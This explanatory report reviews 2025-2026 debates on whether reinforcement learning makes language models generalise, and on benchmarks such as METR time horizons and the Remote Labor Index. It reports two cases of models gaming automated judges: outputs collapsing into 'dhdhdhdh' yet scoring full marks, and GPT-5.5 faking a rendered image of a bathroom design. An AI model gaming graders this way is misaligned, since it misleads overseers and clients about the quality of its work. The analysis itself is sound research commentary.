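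He also claimed that researchers were "not seeing transfer anywhere", and that when models do generalise well, it is because people adjusted them until they did. The experiments on RL only partly support this. Nguyen and colleagues found that training on some problems made models forget how to solve others. But in the string-function experiment by Yuan and colleagues, RL on compositions of functions roughly doubled success at a number game that was not part of the RL training.

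Sutton has since co-founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he puts language models at roughly a quarter of intelligence. That is a more favorable view than "dead end", the phrase in Patel's headline, but he still disagrees with the industry's approach. He and Javed call synthetic data "a big mistake". They say one of their algorithms can fix the tendency to forget, and they aim to build a mind with a trillion parameters that keeps learning and runs on 20 watts.

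### Karpathy on credit and the coming decade

In Patel's interview *Andrej Karpathy*, Karpathy objected to how RL assigns credit, because a correct answer reinforces every step of the attempt, including the wrong turns. He called this "sucking supervision through a straw", because a minute or more of work produces a single number. A person who had solved the problem would review the solution and decide which parts went well.

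Karpathy said that RL is "terrible" but that everything before it was much worse. Earlier methods could only imitate people, he said, while RL can improve a model without expert solutions to copy and discover answers that no person would have found.

To grade every step, developers have tried using language models as judges, and Karpathy explained how that goes wrong. In one training run, the reward jumped to the maximum, as if the model had mastered mathematics. Its solutions began sensibly and then turned into "dhdhdhdh". No such string had appeared in the judge's training data, and the judge gave it full marks. Developers can train the judge to reject this string, but the retrained judge will have other weaknesses. Karpathy thought that training against such a judge might work for 10 or 20 steps, but not for 100 or 1,000.

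He expected the field to need "three or four or five more" major updates to its algorithms. He was criticising RL as developers practised it in 2025, but he thought the problems were solvable, so his criticism doesn't imply that RL had reached its limit.

Karpathy's estimate that general intelligence was about a decade away had a weaker basis. He described a working agent as something a company could hire as an employee or intern, and said agents still lacked continual learning and reliable computer use, among other things. When Patel asked why this would take ten years instead of one or fifty, Karpathy said it was an intuition from about 15 years of watching predictions in the field. He described his timeline as five to ten times more pessimistic than many. Fortune (2025) wrote that the interview had "sent shockwaves through the tech world".

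Karpathy had just written nanochat, a program of about 8,000 lines that covers every stage of building a small chatbot. Coding agents had been little help, and he preferred autocomplete. For example, he had replaced a standard routine for coordinating eight GPUs with his own, and the models kept trying to put the standard one back. He took this as a sign that models are poor at writing code nobody has written before. This made him doubt that AI would soon speed up AI research, and he agreed that it was part of why his timelines were longer.

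This part of the argument was out of date within two months. The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"* reports that Karpathy did about 80% of his coding by hand in November and left about 80% of it to agents in December. He wrote that Claude and OpenAI's Codex had crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence". Fortune (2026) reported in March that he again dated the tipping point to December and described its effect on him as a "psychosis". He still advised programmers to watch the models "like a hawk", saying that they build on wrong assumptions without checking and may write 1,000 lines where 100 would do.

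According to The Decoder's headline, Karpathy called agents "useless" in October, which exaggerates his reversal. In the same interview, he called Claude and Codex extremely impressive and said he used them daily. His remark that agents "just don't work" was about replacing an employee. He later reversed his judgement of coding agents, but he gave no new date for general intelligence in these later statements. But since the weakness in coding was one of his reasons for expecting a long wait, his ten-year estimate has less support than it did.

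He didn't turn against RL in the meantime either. In a review of 2025 that Willison (2025) quotes, he called RLVR the "de facto new major stage" of training and said it led models to develop strategies that look like reasoning to people.

### Sutskever's two students

Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence. In Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever*, he said he was puzzled that models did very well on hard tests while their economic effect lagged far behind. As an example, he said a model asked to fix a bug might introduce a second one, then bring back the first when told about the second.

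He suggested that RL might make models too single-minded. He also suspected that developers choose RL tasks with the tests in mind, because they want good scores at launch. In pretraining they could use all the text available, but in RL they have to decide what the model practises.

Sutskever compared two students to explain why this would hurt. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, works through every problem and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does well. Patel agreed that the second would probably have the better career. Sutskever thought that models are a more extreme version of the first student, because developers collect every competition problem in existence and then generate variations.

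His underlying claim was that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". Part of the gap is that models need far more data. A person who took in 30,000 words a day would reach about 160 million in 15 years. Meta trained Llama 3 on some 15 trillion tokens, tens of thousands of times as much. Yet a 15-year-old, who knows far less than the models, wouldn't make some of their mistakes.

Evolution might account for the difference. Sutskever attributed to Yann LeCun the argument that people learn to drive after about ten hours of practice, and replied that their vision is already very good by then. He remembered being fascinated by cars at the age of five, and thought he could have recognised them well enough to drive. Evolution may have prepared people for seeing and moving, but it can't have prepared them for mathematics or programming, which are too recent. Since people learn those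 efficiently too, he inferred that the brain uses some better general learning principle. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because older abilities such as planning and language could help with the new subjects.

LeCun drew a more drastic conclusion. He had long argued that systems trained mainly on text would not reach human-level intelligence. In November 2025 he announced that he was leaving his job as Meta's chief AI scientist to start a company that would build world models, which learn from video and other sensory data to predict what will happen next. These resemble one part of Sutton's proposed agent, which learns about the world by predicting the consequences of actions. But LeCun has traditionally given rewards a much smaller role than Sutton does.

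Sutskever agreed with Sutton that a value function would help. Under current methods, a model that wastes a thousand steps on a hopeless approach learns nothing until the attempt ends and is graded, whereas a value function could supply a signal as soon as the model gives up. But he added that anything a value function can do is possible without one, "just more slowly". He saw poor credit assignment, which was central to Karpathy's criticism, as a matter of efficiency, and didn't expect that fixing it would make models generalise as people do.

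### The age of research

Sutskever divided recent history into an age of research from 2012 to 2020 and an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025. Scaling appealed to companies as a low-risk investment because more data and compute reliably gave a better model. But text is finite, and compute was already very large. He thought another hundredfold increase would make a difference but not transform everything, so the field needed new ideas again. New ideas can be tested without the largest computers. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was developed using no more than 64 GPUs for any experiment.

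Sutskever expected current methods to "go some distance and then peter out", but said in the next sentence that they would also keep improving. Three days after the interview came out, he clarified on X that scaling current methods would keep bringing improvements and that progress wouldn't stall, but that "something important" would still be missing, according to an update in The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025). The Decoder describes this as walking back his comments. He did drop the suggestion that progress would peter out, but he had already said in the interview that something was missing.

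The clarified version is difficult to test. Better models can't refute it, because Sutskever expects them, and he wouldn't describe the missing principle, saying that circumstances made it hard to discuss. He also had a stake in the claim, because his company, Safe Superintelligence, had raised $3 billion, much less than its largest competitors, and would do better if ideas mattered more than scale. He forecast that a system that learns as well as a person, and then becomes superhuman, would arrive in 5 to 20 years, or between 2030 and 2045.

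### Paying for practice

Patel gave his own view on 2 December in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025). He points to the companies that build RL environments to teach models skills such as using a web browser or making financial models in Excel. He argues that teaching these skills in advance is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that if they won't, general intelligence isn't close, since people don't have to rehearse every piece of software they may ever need.

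Patel illustrates the problem with a conversation over dinner. A biologist said she had recently had to decide whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that image classification was a textbook problem and they could easily train a model for it. Patel thought the researcher had missed the point. A laboratory has many such small tasks, which depend on how it prepares its slides and change from day to day. Nobody will build a training programme for each task, and human workers are valuable because they don't need one. Patel (2025) had already made this objection in a June essay, after spending more than a hundred hours trying to build small tools with language models for his podcast. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied to that essay in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, writing that he was less sceptical than Patel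 on many of its points.

The essay responds to two objections. The first is that developers might need RL only to build an automated AI researcher, which would then invent a better way to learn. Patel finds it implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem people have failed to solve for decades. He adds that developers also train models to make good PowerPoint slides, which an automated researcher wouldn't need to do. The second objection is that teaching a skill once is more efficient than having every copy learn it separately. Patel accepts this for common tools such as browsers, but thinks most jobs depend on knowledge specific to one company.

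The spending is better evidence about models in 2025 than about the future. For example, a company should buy a set of spreadsheet tasks that costs $1 million and brings in $3 million over the following year, even if it expects that a model two years later will need no such training. It may also hope that practice in many environments will carry over to new ones. He, Chen and colleagues later found that adding environments helped agents more than adding tasks or attempts, though this doesn't show that the agents learned anything after training ended.

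Patel also rejects the explanation that companies are just slow to adopt new technology. Companies hire people all the time, he argues, and a model with human abilities would be easier to bring in than a new employee because it could read all of a company's messages in minutes. He infers the models' limits from their developers' revenue, which he puts four orders of magnitude below what knowledge workers earn. The gap was still enormous but closer to three orders of magnitude, since the leading developers were earning roughly $30 billion a year by the end of 2025 and knowledge workers earn tens of trillions.

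His forecasts were less pessimistic than the argument might suggest. He expected a developer to release something called continual learning in 2026, but thought human-level continual learning would take another 5 to 10 years. He expected developers to be earning hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030 without having automated all knowledge work. He expected general intelligence, which he defined as the ability to automate 95% of knowledge work, within a decade or two.

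### The case for extrapolating

Other researchers thought that the critics were looking at present failures and ignoring the trend. Julian Schrittwieser, who had worked on AlphaZero at Google DeepMind and was now at Anthropic, made this argument on 27 September in a post called "Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again". He compared the mood to early 2020, when many people dismissed the pandemic because case numbers were still low. He cited METR's time horizons, among other evidence, and predicted that models would work autonomously for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026, that at least one would match human experts across many industries by the end of that year, and that models would frequently outperform experts by the end of 2027.

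The first date is an extrapolation from GPT-5's time horizon, which was 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025. Reaching eight hours takes 1.8 doublings. That would happen in April 2026 at the 2025 rate of one doubling every 135 days, or in late August at the slower historical rate of one every 210 days. In this argument, Schrittwieser assumed that the trend would continue and didn't answer Sutton or Sutskever on why models would learn as people do. In Turck's podcast *Are We Misreading the AI Exponential?*, he said he expected fast but smooth progress, without a sudden jump.

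Google's Gemini 3 came out a week before the Sutskever interview. Oriol Vinyals, one of the project's leaders at Google DeepMind, credited improvements to both pretraining and post-training, and wrote that the jump from the previous version was as big as any the team had seen. He also saw much room for improvement in post-training. Vinyals was praising his own team's product at launch, but Sutskever also said that the Gemini team seemed to have found a way to get more out of pretraining.

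Anthropic, led by Dario Amodei, had made the boldest forecast with a date. In March 2025, it told the US government that it expected powerful AI, meaning systems that match Nobel Prize winners across most fields, by late 2026 or early 2027.

### Which statements 2026 could test

| Speaker | Statement | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sutton | Systems that learn from experience will supersede language models | Hasn't happened; he gave no date |
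| Karpathy | Coding agents are little help with unusual code | He changed his mind in December 2025 |
| Karpathy | General intelligence is about a decade away | Open until about 2035 |
| Sutskever | Scaling will keep bringing improvements | Correct so far |
| Sutskever | Something important will still be missing | No agreed test |
| Patel | A developer will release something called continual learning in 2026 | Testable, but a label would satisfy it |
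| Patel | Human-level continual learning will take 5 to 10 years more | Open until the 2030s |
| Schrittwieser | Models will work for eight hours on their own by mid-2026 | Correct on METR's measure |
| Schrittwieser | A model will match experts across many industries by the end of 2026 | Depends on whether one tests single tasks or whole jobs |
| Anthropic | Powerful AI by late 2026 or early 2027 | Open for a few more months |

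Models reached Schrittwieser's eight hours earlier than he had predicted. In January 2026, a forecaster who writes for the blog Planned Obsolescence predicted a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, three times his figure. In *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she reports that this already seemed clearly too conservative by early March. But a time horizon is the length of tasks that a model completes only half the time, so an employer would hesitate to call an eight-hour horizon a full day's autonomous work.

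These results can't settle the dispute about learning on the job, because METR gives each model a self-contained task. A better test would put a model and a new employee into the same unfamiliar company for six months, without the developer retraining the model, and compare how much each improved. If the model improved as much as the employee across several kinds of work, Patel's main objection would fail, and so would much of Sutton's and Sutskever's. If the model didn't improve, all three would have a strong case, even if it had started well ahead of the employee.

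In July 2026, Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, described two shifts in opinion within a year. Many experts had lengthened their timelines during 2025, but opinion shifted back as evidence of faster progress accumulated. He found that evidence impressive but less decisive than it looked, because models still struggled with complex real-world tasks.

Informed opinion still varies widely. On 27 November 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) summarised a conversation between the forecasters Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo. Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, later than Karpathy's estimate of a decade.

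## Capability gains up to December 2026 and how much reinforcement learning explains

According to METR, by November 2026 the best public models could complete software tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, succeeding half the time. In March 2025 the figure was about an hour. Over a similar period, the share of real freelance projects that an AI agent could finish to a professional standard rose from 2.5% to 41.3%. In mathematics, AI systems moved from olympiad problems to open problems. It is much harder to say how much of this progress came from reinforcement learning, because developers changed several things at once and disclose little about them.

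### From one hour to 27

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) at METR introduced the time horizon in March 2025, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. METR first has skilled people attempt the tasks, which mostly come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, which has the form

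P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^β)

where t is the time a person needs, H is the time horizon and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, the agent succeeds half the time.

If β is 0.8, for example, a model with a horizon of 27 hours would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of just under five hours, but 99% of the time only on tasks of about five minutes. Tasks of similar length can also differ in how hard they are for a model. METR's page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third and always failed at another third.

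| METR's estimate from | Model | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | about 1 hour |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | about 5 hours |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours |
| November 2026 | Best public models, on harder tasks | up to 27 hours |

The longer horizons are very uncertain. The figures for the two Opus models come from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), which gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. Few of METR's tasks were hard enough to distinguish between models at that level. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks, and in November it added much longer tasks.

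*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates a doubling time of about 3.6 months using the new tasks. The first and last rows of the table would give a slower rate, 4.75 doublings in 20 months or one every 4.2 months, but they come from different sets of tasks. The change in tasks also makes it harder to compare results with forecasts. In January, Cotra predicted 24 hours, which she soon considered too low. November's best figure was only slightly higher than her prediction, but it came from tasks that didn't exist when she made it.

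The doubling time of METR's time horizons is more certain than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to allow for errors in the estimates of how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, while a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that makes every task look twice as long doubles every horizon but doesn't change the doubling time. The trend would be wrong if the error grew with the length of the task. That could happen if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest testers, but ErnestScribbler couldn't check whether it did.

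Doubling the time a task takes a human also doesn't always make it harder for a model by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that 30-minute tasks were hardly harder for AI than two-minute tasks, but that difficulty rose steadily with length outside that range. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the earlier progress look less impressive, but it doesn't explain the gains since March 2025, because the best models had already passed 30 minutes by then.

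### Freelance projects that people judge

The Remote Labor Index covers very different work. The Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs built it from 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, product design, video, audio and data analysis. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with a paid professional's and count it as a success only if it is at least as good.

When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of its 240 projects. By mid-2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

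One client wanted a new 3D model of an engagement ring, with a marquise-cut stone in place of the emerald-cut one, and realistic pictures of it in rose and yellow gold. Fable 5's ring was far better than those of earlier models, but the prongs holding the stone were crudely rounded. A client would not have accepted it, so it scored nothing. Because projects either pass or fail, a modest improvement in quality can make many nearly acceptable ones pass at once. The rise from 15.8% to 41.3% therefore doesn't mean that Fable 5.2 is 2.6 times as capable as Fable 5.

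### From olympiad problems to open ones

In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. The problems were new, but the people who set them knew the solutions and had chosen problems that a very good school student could solve in a few hours.

In 2026, AI systems did mathematics on a different scale, though not all of it was new in the same way. Claude Fable 5.2 formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, according to Anthropic. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles completed the proof in the 1990s, with help from Richard Taylor on a crucial step. For a prime exponent p of at least 5, it works roughly like this:

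1. Suppose that aᵖ + bᵖ = cᵖ had a solution. One could then write down the curve y² = x(x − aᵖ)(x + bᵖ).
2. Ken Ribet had shown that this curve could not be modular, which means that it could not correspond to a certain kind of highly symmetric function.
3. Wiles showed that every curve of this type is modular. The curve therefore can't exist, and neither can the solution.

To formalise the proof, the model had to write out every inference in a language that a proof-checking program accepts, including those in the large body of theory behind steps 2 and 3. The formal version was new, but it used an existing argument. Wiles's paper and many explanations of it could have been in the model's pretraining data.

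The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 was different because there was no existing proof to translate. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, the same model with different safeguards, also solved two open problems in black hole physics. Skill at olympiad problems or better recall of the literature would not explain results like these.

### Scores that do not share a scale

These results measure different things, so they don't belong on a single chart. In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) argues that a claim about how fast AI is improving needs a scale on which every unit represents the same amount of improvement, just as every degree Celsius represents the same difference in temperature. No benchmark provides such a scale. A score can jump because a model crossed a threshold, or stay flat because the test has no harder questions left.

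The two indices for practical work can't use the same kind of measurement. The time horizon is based on the assumption that tasks which take people longer are harder for AI. The Center for AI Safety found that this isn't true of freelance projects, where success rates stayed level or rose slightly as the time a professional had needed increased. Models finish some coding and digital art that takes a person hours, but fail at transcribing a piece of music, which a skilled musician can do quickly.

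The ranking of models also depends on the choice of tasks. GPT-6 Astra led Epoch AI's overall capabilities index with 166 points, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 164. According to Lee's breakdown in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, below Fable 5.1's 167.

### Several causes at once

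Progress clearly sped up when reasoning models appeared. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) compared how well different curves fit four measures of progress. For Epoch AI's own index, METR's time horizon (on a logarithmic scale) and a combined mathematics index, the best fit was one straight line for ordinary models and another for reasoning models. The reasoning models began with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as ordinary models.

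This doesn't isolate the effect of RL, because heavier RL, more inference compute and long chains of thought all arrived within a few months of each other. Progress didn't accelerate on the fourth measure, WeirdML V2, in which models get five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't aimed their RL at such restricted conditions. If so, the lack of acceleration would suggest that RL produced the gains on the other measures, but there was only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a change reliably.

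One can still roughly estimate how much the whole package of changes contributed. Before 2024, time horizons doubled about every seven months. At that rate, one hour in March 2025 would have become about seven hours by November 2026, or 2.9 doublings. The actual figure of 27 hours takes 4.75 doublings, so about 40% of the doublings are beyond the old pace. This estimate assumes that the two task sets are comparable and that the old pace would have continued without RL. If larger pretraining runs were bringing smaller gains, as Newport believed, the package accounts for more than 40%. If larger runs would have kept working as well as before, but developers neglected them in favour of RL, then RL also accounts for some of the progress expected at the old pace.

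Within the package, the shares may not even have a definite size. Suppose that a model had these scores on some benchmark:

| | Short reasoning | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 20% | 25% |
| After RL | 30% | 80% |

Suppose RL alone raises a model's score by 10 points, longer reasoning alone raises it by 5, and the two together raise it by 60. RL then accounts for 10 points of the total if it is added first, but 55 if it is added after longer reasoning. Both calculations are correct, because most of the gain appears only when the two are combined. This hypothetical pattern fits Epoch AI's observation that models such as the original GPT-4 gained little from longer thinking until developers applied RL.

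The effect of RL is easier to isolate in open-weight models with published training stages. DeepSeek's R1-Zero is still the best example, since RL was applied directly to a base model. None of its large gain on the 2024 AIME could have come from better pretraining or tools. Part of the gain came through longer answers, but RL made the answers longer. On this test, at least, RL accounted for most of the finished model's score.

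DeepSeek's later models are less useful for measuring RL's contribution. V4 learned from several specialist models that had gone through RL, so its final training mixed the effects of RL and distillation. RL's effect also depends on pretraining. In the chess experiments of July 2026, the same increase in RL compute produced larger gains in models pretrained on more data. To repeat the R1-Zero comparison for a current leading model, researchers would need the base model and a copy saved after each training stage, and would have to test them with the same tools and the same limit on response length. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't release the base models behind their leading systems.

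AI developers' documents contain little information about what changed from one model to the next. According to *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the training summary in Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2 doesn't differ meaningfully from earlier ones. When Oriol Vinyals explained the improvement in Gemini 3, he didn't say how much of it came from pretraining and how much from post-training.

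Tools and additional agents also make it harder to tell how much of a gain comes from the model itself. For its 2026 tests, the Center for AI Safety let models operate a desktop with more than 30 professional programs, gave them up to 24 hours per project, and added a second agent that criticised the first one's work until it accepted the work or the budget ran out. The Center found that the critic improved the results, so the rise from 4.2% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 15.8% for Fable 5 reflects the new set-up as well as a better model. Opus 4.8 reached only 8.3% with the same set-up, so the set-up doesn't explain the whole rise. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project instead of $50, mainly because its tokens cost more.

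AI doing AI research became another important cause of capability gains in 2026. METR examined Anthropic's internal evidence and concluded that capabilities there had been advancing about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It thought that AI doing research probably explained most of the acceleration (summarised in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Such systems could speed up every part of training, including pretraining data, RL algorithms and practice environments. If METR is right, faster progress in 2026 is poor evidence that RL compute itself brings good returns.

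Outsiders can't properly check how much of the gains reinforcement learning explains. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), to avoid helping other developers. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even full access would not have settled the causes.

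Early in 2026, the forum essay *METR Time Horizons* attributed the fast doubling of time horizons to RL that developers could still scale cheaply. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once RL took up a large share of compute, and return to one doubling every seven months. A commenter thought the slowdown had already begun, because horizons at 80% reliability seemed to have returned to their earlier growth rate after o3. At 50% reliability, METR's November figure of 3.6 months per doubling shows no slowdown, though the forecast also covers 2027. The published data don't show whether RL compute kept growing, developers got more out of it, or something else began driving the growth.

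### Was the proof already in the base model?

Open problems are a severe test of the idea that RL adds nothing new, because there was no existing proof for a base model to memorize. By contrast, a base model might have partly memorized the competition problems that Yue and colleagues used in April 2025.

But success rates multiply across the steps of a proof, as they do in other long tasks. Suppose a proof takes 40 difficult steps, and the base model gets each one right 20% of the time and the trained model 90% of the time. The trained model completes the proof in 1.5% of its attempts, and the base model in about 1 in 10²⁸.

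A proof checker changes this calculation. If a program confirms each step before the model moves on, and the model gets 20 tries at each step, the base model has a 98.8% chance of getting past any one step and a 63% chance of finishing the proof, with at most 800 tries in total. Whether the proof counts as latent in the base model therefore depends on the tools the model is given.

The calculation assumes that somebody has already divided the proof into the right 40 steps. In an open problem, finding that division is often the hardest part. With Alpöge's guidance, Claude didn't have to find the whole route to the Riemann hypothesis alone. A fair comparison would give a base model the same guidance, tools and number of attempts, but nobody has published how often it would succeed.

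The new proofs therefore rule out a simple version of the elicitation claim, in which models only retrieve solutions they have seen, but not the version in which RL makes familiar kinds of steps so reliable that a model can combine them into something new. A mathematician might reasonably call that a new ability, since much human research also consists of combining known techniques.

### Work that no program can check

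METR's November update included tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying a report by *MIT Technology Review*, links this weakness to RL, which is harder to apply when success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm. Choosing a new research direction has both problems.

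Mythos 5.2 showed a similar weakness in a biology exercise from its system card, which Mowshowitz quotes. Most of the experts in the exercise said they couldn't have finished the task in 16 hours without the model. But Anthropic found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment". The model cited papers that were only superficially relevant and overestimated the originality of a small variation on existing work.

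When no program can check a model's answers, developers need another way to score them. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes several, including using written marking criteria and rewarding a model when its own answers agree. These scores only approximate what people want, and a model can learn to exploit the difference, as happened with the judge Karpathy described.

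The Center for AI Safety built an automatic judge for its freelance projects. The judge matched human verdicts on older models because the center had calibrated it on them, but it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.3%. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 made a crude 3D model of a bathroom, then used an image generator to fake the realistic picture that should have been rendered from the model. A judge has to open and inspect the 3D file to notice this, and current models are still poor at operating the software this requires. RL that relied on a judge that missed such fakes would reward models for producing them.

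Even so, the Remote Labor Index is evidence that progress extends beyond tasks that can be checked automatically. No program can decide whether a client would accept a ring design or an animated advertisement, yet the success rate on the index rose more than sixteenfold in about a year. Gains from RL on checkable tasks may have carried over to this kind of work, or developers may have found good enough rewards for design work. Better pretraining and image understanding could also explain the rise.

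Models look less capable in data from inside AI companies than on benchmarks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates based on METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about how their staff use AI. For the same models, the chart-based estimate of the length of task completed 80% of the time was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's.

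Some of this gap may come from requests nobody could have fulfilled, an objection Naam himself lists. Suppose 15% of requests are impossible, for instance because a file is missing. To succeed on 80% of all requests, a model would then have to succeed on 94% of the possible ones. On the curve used above for METR's measure, that alone would cut the 80% horizon to less than a fifth of its length, which would explain a good part of a 33-fold gap but not all. Real work is also less tidy than METR's tasks, which have clear instructions and a definite test of success. METR itself has found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result.

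In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (November 2026) reported that Epoch AI had tried six models on its own staff's work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's capabilities index, met the standard it expects of an employee. METR's human testers are new to the project behind each task, so METR advises comparing a model's time horizon with the work of a new hire. Neither the time horizon nor the Remote Labor Index tests whether a model can learn on the job, the ability that Sutton and Patel found missing.
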